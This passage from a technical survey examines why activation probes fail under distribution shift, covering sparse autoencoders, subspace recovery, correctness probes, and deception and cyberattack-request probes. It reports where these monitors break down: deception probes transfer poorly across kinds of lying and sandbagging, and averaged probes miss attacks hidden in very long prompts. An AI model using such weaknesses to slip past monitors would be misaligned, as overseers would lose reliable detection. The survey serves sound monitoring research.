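The evidence from real models is limited. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, per-example coding with its own learned directions averaged 95.8%, raw activations 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. None of these tasks involved a distribution shift, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. Linear probes may be able to handle some unfamiliar combinations, since the full-space probe scored 0.999 on Smith and colleagues' new jailbreaks, but that test introduced new features as well as new combinations.

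### Improving the SAE, and measuring the improvement

Better training might make latents more general. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault called feature absorption. For instance, a latent for words starting with S may stop responding to short ones because another latent already covers "short words starting with S". The SAE then uses one fewer active latent for those words, but a probe on the general latent misses them.

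Absorption happens when features often occur together, so Narayanaswamy and colleagues disrupted this co-occurrence by replacing 30% of the tokens with "..." before computing the activations for SAE training. On Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets, the average AUROC of SAE probes rose by 1.48 percentage points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 points for Gemma-2-2B. Probes on raw activations still scored higher in both models.

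These gains are small for a test of this size. With 300 balanced examples, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03, and averaging over eight such datasets reduces it to about 0.01. Testing both SAEs on the same examples makes the estimated difference between them more precise than these standard errors imply, but retraining each SAE from a new random initialisation could also change the result.

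Narayanaswamy and colleagues also report gains on spurious correlation removal (SCR), a benchmark based on SHIFT. SCR starts from the same kind of biased probe, zeroes the N latents most associated with the unwanted attribute, and measures how much of the bias disappears. This measurement seems close to what a designer of robust probes needs to know.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that spurious correlation removal (SCR) is a poor measure of an SAE's quality. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations generated from 16,384 known features, and built a perfect SAE whose latents matched the first 4,096 features exactly. With N = 10 latents zeroed, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With N = 500, SAEs whose directions matched the true features better tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). One likely reason is that a perfect SAE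 needs only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so zeroing hundreds more removes useful features.

On real activations, SCR scores sometimes fell during SAE training. They also varied when Chanin reran the benchmark on the same SAE. He estimates that, with one benchmark run per SAE, a difference is reliable only if it exceeds about 3 points at N = 10, or 9 points at N = 500. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report eight SCR comparisons, and in four of them the scores differ by less than 3 points. The other four favour masking, but even a reliable difference in SCR might not indicate a better SAE.

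The most reliable benchmark in Chanin's tests was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. But it measures performance on data similar to the training data, so it doesn't directly measure transfer.

### The basis, the selection rule and lost information

A probe trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents can fail because the SAE discards information, because its latents don't transfer to the target data, or because the probe selects the wrong latents when trained on the source labels.

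Smith and colleagues tested whether the SAE discards information the probe needs by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of on a few latents. This involves no selection of latents, so any loss must come from the SAE. Compared with a probe on the original activations, AUROC fell by about 0.002 on prompts similar to the training data but by 0.048 on shifted ones. With an SAE trained further on conversations, the drop on shifted prompts was 0.039. A probe trained on reconstructions can therefore perform almost as well on similar prompts and still transfer worse. Part of this drop may come from the probe learning a worse direction from the reconstructions, rather than from lost information. Training a probe on reconstructions of the shifted prompts, with their labels, would separate these two causes.

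Two other experiments suggest that the part of an activation the SAE discards, x − x̂, carries useful information. When Bricken and colleagues' SAE classifier did worse than the one on raw activations, giving it the output of a second classifier trained on x − x̂ closed the gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) identified the 50 latents that best accounted for the score of a deception probe on Qwen3-8B. Deleting them changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on raw activations. The full-space probe therefore used information beyond those latents, either in other latents or in x − x̂.

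The selection rule lets spurious features through. Bricken and colleagues' classifier relied on a latent for academic formatting instructions, because such instructions were more common in the harmless training prompts. When they added requests such as a word limit and research quotes to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier judged almost all of them harmless. The raw-activation classifier failed in the same way. Deleting the latent and retraining made no difference on the human-written prompts and lowered performance on most of the synthetic ones, which had the same correlation between formatting instructions and harmlessness.

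The small gains from Kantamneni and colleagues' pruning also suggest that the latents themselves were a bigger problem than how they were selected. But pruning could only remove latents from a set of eight already selected using the source labels. A latent that transfers well but separates the source classes weakly would not have been in that set.

SAE latents can still be useful without labels for selecting them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained detectors using only safe text, then flagged anything that looked unusual. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, switching one of these detectors from raw activations to SAE latents raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806.

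For labelled probes, the evidence suggests that the main limitation is the SAE itself, which loses information and has latents that are narrower than their descriptions. How much a better rule for selecting latents could recover is unknown. Yoo and Skapars answered that question for principal components by searching with target labels, but none of these studies did the same for SAE latents.

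## Recovering a subspace from several domains or a few target labels

A single source dataset gives little sign of which features are spurious, so the methods described so far have relied on variance, a person's interpretation of the components, or features learned from general text. A researcher with more labelled data can instead calculate the subspace, by comparing several sources to find which features change between settings, or by using a few target labels to find which features still work in the new setting.

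### Discarding what moves between sources

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, start from a simple model of how the data arise. They call each source an environment. In environment e, an example with label y (+1 or −1) has invariant features z_c and spurious features z_e, which follow normal distributions:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I)

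z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I)

The mean μ_c and the variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² can differ between them. The activation is a fixed linear mixture,

x = A z_c + B z_e

where the columns of A and B are the directions of the invariant and spurious features. These directions don't have to be perpendicular, but none can be a weighted sum of the others.

Their first algorithm is ISR-Mean, where ISR stands for invariant-feature subspace recovery. It has four steps:

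1. In each environment, average the activations of the positive examples. With unlimited data, this mean is Aμ_c + Bμ_e.
2. Run PCA on the means. PCA subtracts their overall average, which cancels the shared term Aμ_c, so what remains varies only along the columns of B.
3. Discard the directions along which the means vary, and keep everything perpendicular to them.
4. Pool the data from all environments and train an ordinary linear classifier on the remaining coordinates.

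Suppose the first of two coordinates is a core feature and the second is spurious, and the positive examples in three environments have these means:

| Environment | Mean of the positives | After subtracting the average, (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |

The negatives have the same means with the signs reversed. The means of the positives vary only along the second axis, so ISR-Mean discards that axis and trains on the first. The spurious feature predicts the label in the same direction in all three environments, so pooling the data wouldn't remove it. The pooled difference of class means points along (1, 2), as in the earlier two-feature example. In a target where the positives average (1, −2), their average score is −3 along (1, 2) and 1 along the first axis.

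The method also works when the features overlap. If the core feature lies along (1, 0) and the spurious one lies along (1, 1), with the spurious feature's strength being 1, 2 and 3 in the three environments, the positive means are (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). These means vary along (1, 1), so ISR-Mean keeps the perpendicular direction, (1, −1), and the spurious feature adds nothing to a score along it. The linear discriminant in Marks and Tegmark's example tilted towards the same direction.

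### How many environments it takes

The means of E environments can vary along at most E − 1 directions, so ISR-Mean needs at least d_s + 1 environments to find all d_s dimensions of the spurious features. Wang and colleagues prove that ISR-Mean returns the best classifier that uses only the invariant features if it has that many environments, unlimited data in each, and spurious means that vary along all d_s dimensions. Invariant risk minimisation, an older method, needs just as many environments under this model, and its optimisation can also get stuck in a poor solution.

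The requirement arises partly because the model is symmetric. The negative mean mirrors the positive one, so it adds no new direction. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and lets each of K classes have its own spurious means. The method then needs only ⌈d_s/K⌉ + 1 environments (the brackets mean rounding up). With two classes and ten spurious dimensions, that is 6 environments instead of 11.

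The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead of means. Among the positive examples in environment e, the covariance is

Σ_e = σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ

Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the invariant term:

Σ₁ − Σ₂ = (σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ

ISR-Cov keeps the directions along which this difference is zero. For example, if the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 4 in one environment and 1 and 9 in the other, the differences are 0 and −5, so ISR-Cov keeps the first axis and drops the second. Two environments are enough for any number of spurious dimensions, as long as the spurious variance differs between them. If the two variances are close, sampling noise can hide the difference, so in practice Wang and colleagues combine the subspaces from several pairs of environments.

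On synthetic data with five invariant and five spurious features, both algorithms matched the ideal classifier once there were six environments. When the spurious variances differed, ISR-Cov needed only two.

### ISR on trained networks

Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, the benchmarks that Holstege and colleagues later used for whitening. They treated each value of the spurious attribute as an environment, so each benchmark had two, such as water and land backgrounds in Waterbirds. They then replaced the last layer of a trained network with an ISR classifier. The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of GroupDRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group.

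| Benchmark | Ordinary network | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov | GroupDRO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

Both algorithms improved the ordinary network on every benchmark, including MultiNLI, where whitening made no significant difference. But GroupDRO, which also uses attribute labels, did better. Adding ISR to the GroupDRO networks changed their worst-group accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.7 points.

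A test on frozen features from CLIP, an image-text network, is closer to ordinary probing. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 53.0% for a plain linear probe, 71.8% for ISR-Mean and 55.8% for ISR-Cov. Giving more weight to the small groups raised the plain probe's accuracy to 82.5%, and adding ISR-Mean raised it to 85.1%. Someone who already has attribute labels can therefore get most of the benefit by reweighting.

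ISR may still be useful when attribute labels are scarce. With labels for a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Mean reached 73.4% on the ordinary network, only 2.7 points below its result with all the labels.

These benchmarks don't fit the generative model well. In the model, the spurious feature changes sign with the label within each environment, but every image in the water environment has a water background, whichever kind of bird it shows. ISR-Mean still finds a useful direction because waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land differ mainly in their backgrounds. In effect, it deletes a direction for a known attribute, much as concept erasure does.

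### When the wrong feature moves

ISR needs class and environment labels for each example, but no target data. Its main weakness is that it assumes spurious features vary between environments and core features don't. If the positive means in the example were (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2), ISR-Mean would discard the core feature and keep the spurious one. Deception datasets could easily show this pattern, since lies may be more blatant in some scenarios than in others. ISR also keeps any spurious feature that is equally strong in every environment.

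Differences in topic are also a problem for ISR-Mean. The average lie about share trading differs from the average lie in a sandbagging test in many ways unrelated to lying, and ISR-Mean would use the few directions it can remove on the largest of these differences. With the four deception datasets that Yoo and Skapars used, it could remove at most three directions, or six with the version for asymmetric classes. Subtracting each dataset's own mean first, as Bürger and colleagues did for truth, would remove topic differences that are the same for both classes.

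The only language model in these tests is BERT, which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on MultiNLI itself. They didn't try ISR on a large generative model. ISR-Cov would be especially hard to use there, because a few hundred examples give a very noisy estimate of a covariance matrix with thousands of rows.

### Source directions with target weights

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, consider a researcher who has thousands of source labels and a handful of target labels. Their method uses the source to choose a subspace and the target to choose a direction within it:

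1. Find the direction that best predicts the source labels.
2. Find the best direction perpendicular to all those found so far, and repeat until there are k directions.
3. Reduce each activation to its k coordinates along these directions, and train a linear classifier on them with the target labels.

Like Project and Probe, INLP finds a series of perpendicular probe directions, but it deletes them from the activations. Project and Probe chooses its directions with source labels and fits their weights with target labels. Yoo and Skapars' greedy search does the reverse, so when a component's source weight has the wrong sign for the target, the search can only leave that component out, whereas Project and Probe can correct the sign and use it.

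The first direction is an ordinary source-trained probe, and later directions differ from it only because they have to be perpendicular. When Chen and colleagues dropped this constraint, the method often found only shortcut features and failed on many of the larger shifts. With the constraint, the earliest directions on Waterbirds were closer to the background than to the bird, but a small set of directions covered both.

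### Bias and variance

The number of directions involves a trade-off. Let w_T be the best linear classifier for the target, U the matrix whose columns are the k source directions, and M the number of target labels. Leaving out constants and a term that doesn't depend on k, Chen and colleagues bound how much worse the fitted classifier is than w_T:

extra target loss ≲ ‖(I − UUᵀ)w_T‖ + √(k/M)

The first term is the bias, the length of the part of w_T outside the subspace, and it shrinks as k grows. The second term is the variance, the error from estimating k weights from only M examples, and it grows with k.

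With 16 target labels and activations of 1,024 dimensions, the variance term is √(1024/16) = 8 for a full-space probe and 1 for a probe on 16 directions. Using 16 random directions would reduce the variance term as much, but would leave about √(1 − 16/1024), or 99%, of w_T's length outside the subspace. Source-trained directions do better to the extent that the source and target need similar classifiers. If there is no shift, the first direction matches w_T and the bias is zero with k = 1. A larger shift tends to require more directions, and fitting them takes more target labels.

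Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA are consistent with this. A single direction worked best when the target images followed the source correlation, but images that went against it required more directions.

### Results by number of target labels

The final version, by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), gives accuracies for different numbers of labels. All the experiments used activations from frozen image networks. The table lists a full-space probe trained on the target labels first, then Project and Probe. "Balanced" targets contain equal numbers of images from each group, and "minority" targets contain only images that go against the source correlation.

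| Target labels per class | Waterbirds, balanced | Waterbirds, minority | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.4 / 94.1 | 83.2 / 91.0 | 60.1 / 77.4 | 84.8 / 89.1 |
| 8 | 86.8 / 94.2 | 91.5 / 91.2 | 66.3 / 78.2 | 89.0 / 91.3 |
| 32 | 90.4 / 94.1 | 94.9 / 94.5 | 72.3 / 79.4 | 94.5 / 93.4 |
| 128 | 94.0 / 94.4 | 96.8 / 96.9 | 78.4 / 81.8 | 95.9 / 96.4 |

The gains are largest with two labels per class and mostly disappear by 128. On the minority targets, they disappear with fewer labels, and the full-space probe is slightly better at 32 labels per class.

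Chen and colleagues also tested random subspaces, a control missing from the experiments on deception probes. With two labels per class, a random subspace did no better than the full space on either balanced target (82.9% on Waterbirds and 59.2% on CelebA), so the gain there came from the choice of directions. On the Waterbirds minority target, the full space reached 83.2%, a random subspace 88.1% and the chosen subspace 91.0%. The random subspace achieved more than half of the gain, so part of the gain came from having fewer weights to fit.

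Principal components also did worse than the source-trained directions. In a separate comparison with two labels per class, they scored 81.5% on balanced Waterbirds, compared with 91.8% for the source-trained directions, and 61.4% on balanced CelebA, compared with 76.5%.

Part of Project and Probe's advantage over the full-space probe comes from using the source labels at all. A source-trained probe with no target labels scored 86.1% on balanced Waterbirds, higher than the full-space probe trained on two target labels per class. Two other methods that use both the source data and unlabelled images came close to Project and Probe in most comparisons.

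The label counts are also too low, because they leave out the target labels used for tuning. Chen and colleagues chose k, the learning rate and the penalty by accuracy on held-out target data, and also used such data to decide when to stop training. A researcher with only four target labels couldn't do this and would probably get worse results.

Target labels can show which of several perfectly correlated features a probe should use, which source data alone can't. In one dataset, each image is a collage of four pictures. All four predict the label perfectly in the source, but only one does in each target. Source-trained probes scored 61–76% on three of these targets, while Project and Probe, which uses target labels, scored 85–98%. This result depends on the network having separate features for the four pictures, which it had learned from other images.

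Chen and colleagues didn't test the method on language models, where the first stage may work less well. Many perpendicular directions can each separate a small source dataset perfectly, so the order in which the method finds them would be a weaker guide to which ones matter.

### Separating correctness from self-judgement

ISR keeps features that stay the same across sources, but such a feature may not be the intended concept. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines this problem in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. A model that answers correctly usually also judges its answer correct when asked, so a probe could learn to predict this self-judgement instead, and ordinary test data would hardly reveal the difference.

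Lu used four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two domains, mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct. A pair stayed in the study only if the model put the probability of "yes" at 0.3 or below, or 0.7 or above, for both answers. This gives four groups:

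| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model sees the question about correctness. If μ_A is the mean activation of group A, and so on, the difference between the groups where correctness and self-judgement agree is

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

Lu splits it into a correctness direction and a self-judgement direction:

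W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]/2

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]/2

Each formula changes one variable while holding the other fixed, and W_truth + W_meta = W_mix. Groups B and C then show which component dominates. A probe for correctness should score B higher, and a probe for self-judgement should score C higher. Since μ_C − μ_B = W_meta − W_truth, the gap between their average scores along W_mix is

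W_mix·(μ_C − μ_B) = ‖W_meta‖² − ‖W_truth‖²

This result has the same form as the one for truth and polarity, where a probe trained only on affirmative statements ranked negated statements backwards if t_P was longer than t_G.

### Which component transfers

Lu first built an ordinary difference-of-means probe from correct and wrong answers, without using the model's self-judgements. When applied to the other domain, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model accepted (C) above correct answers that the model rejected (B). This held in all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874.

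The next table shows how well the separated directions transferred. Each cell gives the AUROC for transfer from mathematics to films, then from films to mathematics, each averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. All test examples come from groups B and C.

| Model | W_meta predicting self-judgement | W_truth predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 / 0.670 | 0.300 / 0.368 |
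| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 / 0.572 | 0.222 / 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 / 0.781 | 0.286 / 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 / 0.776 | 0.167 / 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred every time, while the correctness direction always ranked the answers backwards. Lu found the same pattern on two other question sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA, without refitting the directions. In the main tests, the difference between the two directions remained after adjusting for the answers' length and probability.

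Transfer doesn't fully explain the failure of W_truth, because it also scored below 0.5 on new questions from its own domain in seven of eight cases. A backwards ranking doesn't prove that the activations lack a correctness direction, however. Within a domain, the gap between the average scores of B and C along W_truth is

W_truth·(μ_B − μ_C) = ‖W_truth‖² − W_truth·W_meta

This gap is negative when W_meta is longer than W_truth and the two overlap enough. For example, if W_meta = (3, 0) and W_truth = (1, 1), the gap is 2 − 3 = −1. Along (0, 1), the part of W_truth perpendicular to W_meta, the gap is +1. Averaging over the groups balances the two variables when estimating W_truth, but a score along W_truth can still depend on self-judgement. Restricting the probe to directions perpendicular to W_meta would be a natural next test, although the estimate might be too noisy to transfer.

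Lu's method needs correctness labels, which have to come from people or answer keys, and self-judgements, which are easy to get from the model. It also needs enough cases where the two conflict. In some of the MMLU checks, group B had only 4 or 13 answers, too few for a firm conclusion. The researcher also has to know which nuisance to measure, as with polarity in TTPD.

The study also covers only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it doesn't show how often correctness probes make this mistake on ordinary answers, where correctness and self-judgement usually agree. But of the three approaches here, only this one has results from large generative language models.

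Whether self-judgement is a spurious feature depends on the probe's purpose. It is spurious if the probe is meant to detect factual errors, because the probe will miss the errors that the model accepts. A lie detector has to compare a model's output with what the model treats as true, so a direction that follows self-judgement may suit it better than one that follows the facts.

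## Broader training data and a different layer

A researcher with labelled data from several domains can also train one full-space probe on all of it. Another option is to keep the same training data and read the activations at a different layer. Both are simpler than choosing a subspace, so subspace selection is worthwhile only if it outperforms them or works where they can't.

### Why breadth helps more than volume

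Suppose the difference between the class means in dataset i is g + c_i, where g is shared by all datasets and c_i is specific to one. A difference-of-means probe trained on m balanced datasets of equal size points along

g + (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m)/m

If the specific parts c_i all have the same length and are perpendicular to g and to one another, the average of m of them is shorter than each one by a factor of √m. For example, if g has length 2 and each c_i has length 6, measured in standard deviations within a class, a probe trained on one dataset has an AUROC of 0.67 on a new dataset of the same type, and a probe trained on nine has 0.84. A probe along g alone would have 0.92. More examples from the first dataset wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of g + c₁ more precise.

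Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found much the same pattern in LLaMA-2 7B. A logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples and 54% accurate on eight other datasets. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, none of which appeared in the eight test datasets. Accuracy on those eight rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with a difference of means. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

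Liu and colleagues also chose where their probes read. They trained a preliminary probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention steps. They then kept the best one or two heads for each training dataset and joined the outputs into one long input. Probes on attention heads beat probes on the residual stream by at least 3 points. The 70% therefore reflects both broad data and the choice of location, which needed only source labels. It is still well below the 79% that logistic regression reached when the training data included the test datasets' own training examples.

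### Three kinds of deception

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The first dataset contains answers to factual questions from models instructed to be honest or to lie, the second contains role-play that requires deception, and the third contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token of the reply. The table shows the AUROCs for the 4B model, then the 27B model.

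| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Every probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of data, and most failed on the others. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. However, some of the low scores, such as the AUROC of 0.147, come from directions that separate the classes well but rank them backwards, so a few labels from the target data would be enough to correct the ranking. The sign also changes with model size, since the probe for instructed lies scored 0.753 on contradicted beliefs in the 12B model.

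### Training on several styles

Kumar next asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a five-year-old's, and applied the probes for instructed lies without retraining them. The average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. In a second experiment, Kumar added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. Kumar reports that this restored the AUROC to about 0.98, and concludes that narrow training data caused the drop.

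The comparison is less clear when both experiments are limited to the same four test styles:

| Average AUROC on the four test styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four other styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery in the 27B model came before any styled data was added to the training set. Kumar explains that the second experiment used layer 34 of that model instead of layer 27. At a fixed layer, the extra styles added only 0.062, mostly on sarcastic and Shakespearean replies. The larger model's disadvantage had also disappeared by the second row, so narrow data can't fully explain it. The 4B scores rose between the experiments too, although Kumar mentions no change of layer for that model, so the experiments may differ in some other way.

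If the layer did make the difference, this did not show in the probes' scores on the source data. Beyond the first 30% of the layers, probes in all four models scored above 0.996 on plain replies.

It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. Between 29% and 41% of the supposed lies contained the correct answer because the model had failed to lie. In the two models checked, the probe for plain replies scored these failed lies as highly as real ones. Kumar infers that the probe detects the instruction to deceive, or the state this instruction produces. The styled prompts all used the same pair of instructions, so a score of 0.98 shows that the probe can recognise the contrast between those instructions in a new style. Kumar doesn't report how the improved probe did on role-play or contradicted beliefs.

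### Does this rule out a single direction?

Kumar claims to reject the hypothesis that deception lies along a single direction. The main evidence comes from probes on the first k principal components of the instructed lies. Across the four models, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with one component, at least 0.90 with five, and at least 0.99 with fifty.

But a probe on k components still reads one direction. The full-space probe does too, and it scored at least 0.998, so a single direction is enough for this dataset. The weak result for k = 1 shows only that the direction with the most variance isn't the one that best separates honest from deceptive replies.

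The poor transfer between datasets also doesn't rule out a direction that works in every domain. Ying and colleagues' joint probe showed that single-domain probes can miss such a direction, and Kumar doesn't report a probe trained on all three kinds of deception.

Kumar concluded from a further test that deception doesn't form a statistically significant subspace even within one dataset. Kumar applied PCA to the differences between paired honest and deceptive activations, then repeated this 1,000 times with the signs of the differences flipped at random. No component from the original run had more variance than the 95th percentile of the flipped runs.

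This result was almost inevitable. Replacing a difference Δ with −Δ leaves ΔΔᵀ unchanged, so flipping signs changes the covariance only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts. In the real data, that average is the direction a difference-of-means probe would read, and subtracting it removes variance. After random flips, the average is close to zero, so subtracting it removes almost no variance. The real components therefore can't have noticeably more variance than the flipped ones, however well structured the data are. The ratios Kumar reports for the first component, all between 0.798 and 1.000, fit this explanation.

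### Matching the data to the kind of deception

A researcher can tailor the training data to the expected target instead of broadening it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the list of facts, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the list of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

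These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The Gemma experiment compared only three layers, and every list of facts consisted of short statements. The result shows that changing the topic of the facts matters little, but other aspects of the training data may still matter, including the instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 instruction pairs, 16 of which each described one type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. They compared three ways of choosing among them on ten deception datasets:

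| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.689 |
| One pair, chosen for its average on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The gain of 0.108 in the last row relies on hindsight, because the same labels were used to choose the pair and to score it. The gain isn't all luck, though, since the best of the 16 pairs on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. A test closer to real use had a synthetic dataset for each type of deception, so that the right pair was known beforehand. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8.

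Matching also leaves much of the problem unsolved. Instructions about concealment raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.518 to only 0.657, and instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the hardest part of MASK from 0.374 to only 0.697.

Natarajan and colleagues argue from these results that developers should build separate probes for the threats they care about rather than one universal detector. But their universal probe was trained on a single instruction pair, the one with the best average. They don't report a probe trained on all the pairs together, so the gain of 0.032 is weak evidence of what broad training could achieve.

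### When more kinds of data are worth collecting

How broad a probe's training data needs to be depends on the concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three concepts in Gemma 3 27B: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training conversations, modelling each on one of the test datasets. For all three concepts, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 examples modelled on a given test dataset to make half of its possible gain on that dataset.

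How well one kind of conversation could replace another depended on the concept. When Checkervarty removed the conversations modelled on the test dataset, the rest of the training set still delivered 95% of the gain in AUROC for high-stakes situations, 90% for harmful replies and about two thirds for instruction-following. With real conversations, the figures were 95%, 76% and 51%. A broad training set therefore adds little for high-stakes situations but much more for instruction-following.

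A practitioner can check this without target data by training a probe on one kind of conversation and testing it on the others in the same training set. In Checkervarty's synthetic data, the median AUROCs for the three concepts were 0.98, 0.86 and 0.80, in the same order as before. Probes transfer poorly between kinds of deception, so deception is probably more like instruction-following than like high-stakes situations.

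Broad data help only if they cover the relevant variation, as with negation in truth probes, so someone still has to know which kinds to include. When the generating models received only a definition of instruction-following and one example, a probe trained on 590 conversations averaged 0.71. The same kind of probe could reach 0.98 when trained on the test distributions.

### Long prompts

Some shifts have little to do with the probe's direction. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google has deployed. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in prompts filled with code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

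| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first probe fails because averaging dilutes the request. A 900-token request makes up 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt. The second probe is trained the same way and differs only in how it combines the token scores, yet it catches nearly all the attacks, though it also raises many false alarms. The weights were already good enough to detect the attacks, so a better subspace would not have solved the main problem.

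The last three probes pass each activation through a small non-linear network and learn which tokens to weight most heavily. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Probes that read short windows worked almost as well without long training prompts.

Neither remedy was enough for every shift. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though it was trained on such attacks, and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

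### Earlier layers in image networks

The clearest evidence for changing the layer comes from image classifiers. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze networks that others had trained on biased data and fitted a linear probe at each layer on the same data. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNets. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several shortcuts.

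| Benchmark | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains were smaller for other shifts, at 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 images with added noise and other corruptions, and 2 points or less on ImageNet pictures in unfamiliar styles.

On Waterbirds, the last layer still held the information. Probes that Uselis and Oh trained on target data reached 93.9% on the last layer and 94.0% on the layer before it, while probes trained with source labels reached 79.4% and 86.7%. As with Yoo and Skapars' deception probes, a good direction existed, but training on source labels led to a different one. Moving to the earlier layer helped because training on source labels there led to a better direction.

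Uselis and Oh chose the best layer with labelled validation data from the target distribution, so these results also use target labels. Choosing among a handful of layers allows much less fitting to the target than searching over subsets of 100 components. A bigger reservation, which also applies to the whitening results, is that the networks had been trained on the biased labels, unlike a general language model.

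### Reading inside a layer

*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) tested probes at eight points within each layer of a vision transformer, including the middle of the feed-forward step, where the vector is temporarily four times as long. On images with speckle noise, probes reading there were 63.4% accurate at the best layer, compared with 59.8% for the residual stream. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they were less accurate than residual-stream probes, at 85.3% compared with 92.1%.

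In that study, the benchmark images differed in kind from those the network learned from, but each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of images. The results therefore measure how informative the activations are, not whether a probe transfers to a different kind of image.

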